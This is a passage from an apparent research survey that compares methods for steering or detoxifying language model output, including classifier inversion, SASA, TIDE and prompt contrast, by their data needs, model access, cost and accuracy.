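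One obvious way to write a new text is classifier inversion, which searches for a code to generate the text from that makes the classifiers as confident as possible. Bing and Shao tried this with restaurant reviews, controlling sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense. The codes they found scored well on the classifiers, but an outside evaluator found the intended attributes in the finished reviews only 41% to 47% of the time, where chance was about 42.5%. Many of the texts were repetitive or had nothing to do with restaurants.

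The search had found codes unlike any the model had seen in training. They were three to seven times as far from the typical training code as codes that worked were. In a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, they changed the hidden states about 40 times as much as a code from a real review did.

Penalising unusual codes raised accuracy to 57.4% for GPT-2 and 52.8% for LLaMA. A small network that predicts the average code for each combination of attributes beat every version of inversion by 7 to 29 percentage points.

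SASA is less prone to this failure because it chooses among real tokens that are already plausible under the model. TIDE moves the embeddings away from real tokens, but it scores the finished text, so the score would reflect a failure.

### Comparison with descriptions in words

The methods differ most in what they need before they can control a new attribute:

| Method | Labelled data or outside model | Access to the generating model | Extra work |
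|---|---|---|---|
| Self-debiasing and prompt contrast | None | Next-token probabilities | One run per description |
| SASA | 500,000 to 2 million labelled comments | Probabilities and hidden states | 7% to 38% more time |
| DSCD | Pairs of safe and unsafe answers | Hidden states of all layers | Predictions from several layers |
| Value-filtered decoding | At least 80,000 labelled answers, plus safe texts | Sampling and hidden states | Up to 40 candidates per token |
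| TIDE | A toxicity scorer | Input embeddings | Dozens of trial continuations |
| SAD | 500 to 1,000 unsafe texts | Predictions at each position | Comparison with every unsafe text |

With a prompted method, someone who wants less condescension towards older people can describe it in a one-line prompt. SASA would need a large set of comments labelled for condescension, and TIDE would need a scorer that recognises it. But once SASA has learned its boundary, it needs less computation than prompt contrast, which doubles the amount required.

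None of the methods in the table suits a typical closed model. Saglam and Kalogerias call their approach "black-box" because it needs no parameters or hidden states, but it takes embeddings as input, and commercial services usually accept only text.

There is little evidence on which approach recognises attributes more accurately. SASA's comparison with self-debiasing is the only direct one, and it covers one attribute and a model from 2019. No experiment has compared these methods with prompt contrast on a recent instruction-tuned model.

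Researchers can also combine the two approaches. The network used in value-filtered decoding learned from a prompted model's labels, so a person could describe a new attribute in words, have a model label examples and train a fast internal classifier on them. The generating model would then not need to process the description at every token, but the classifier would also learn the prompted model's mistakes.
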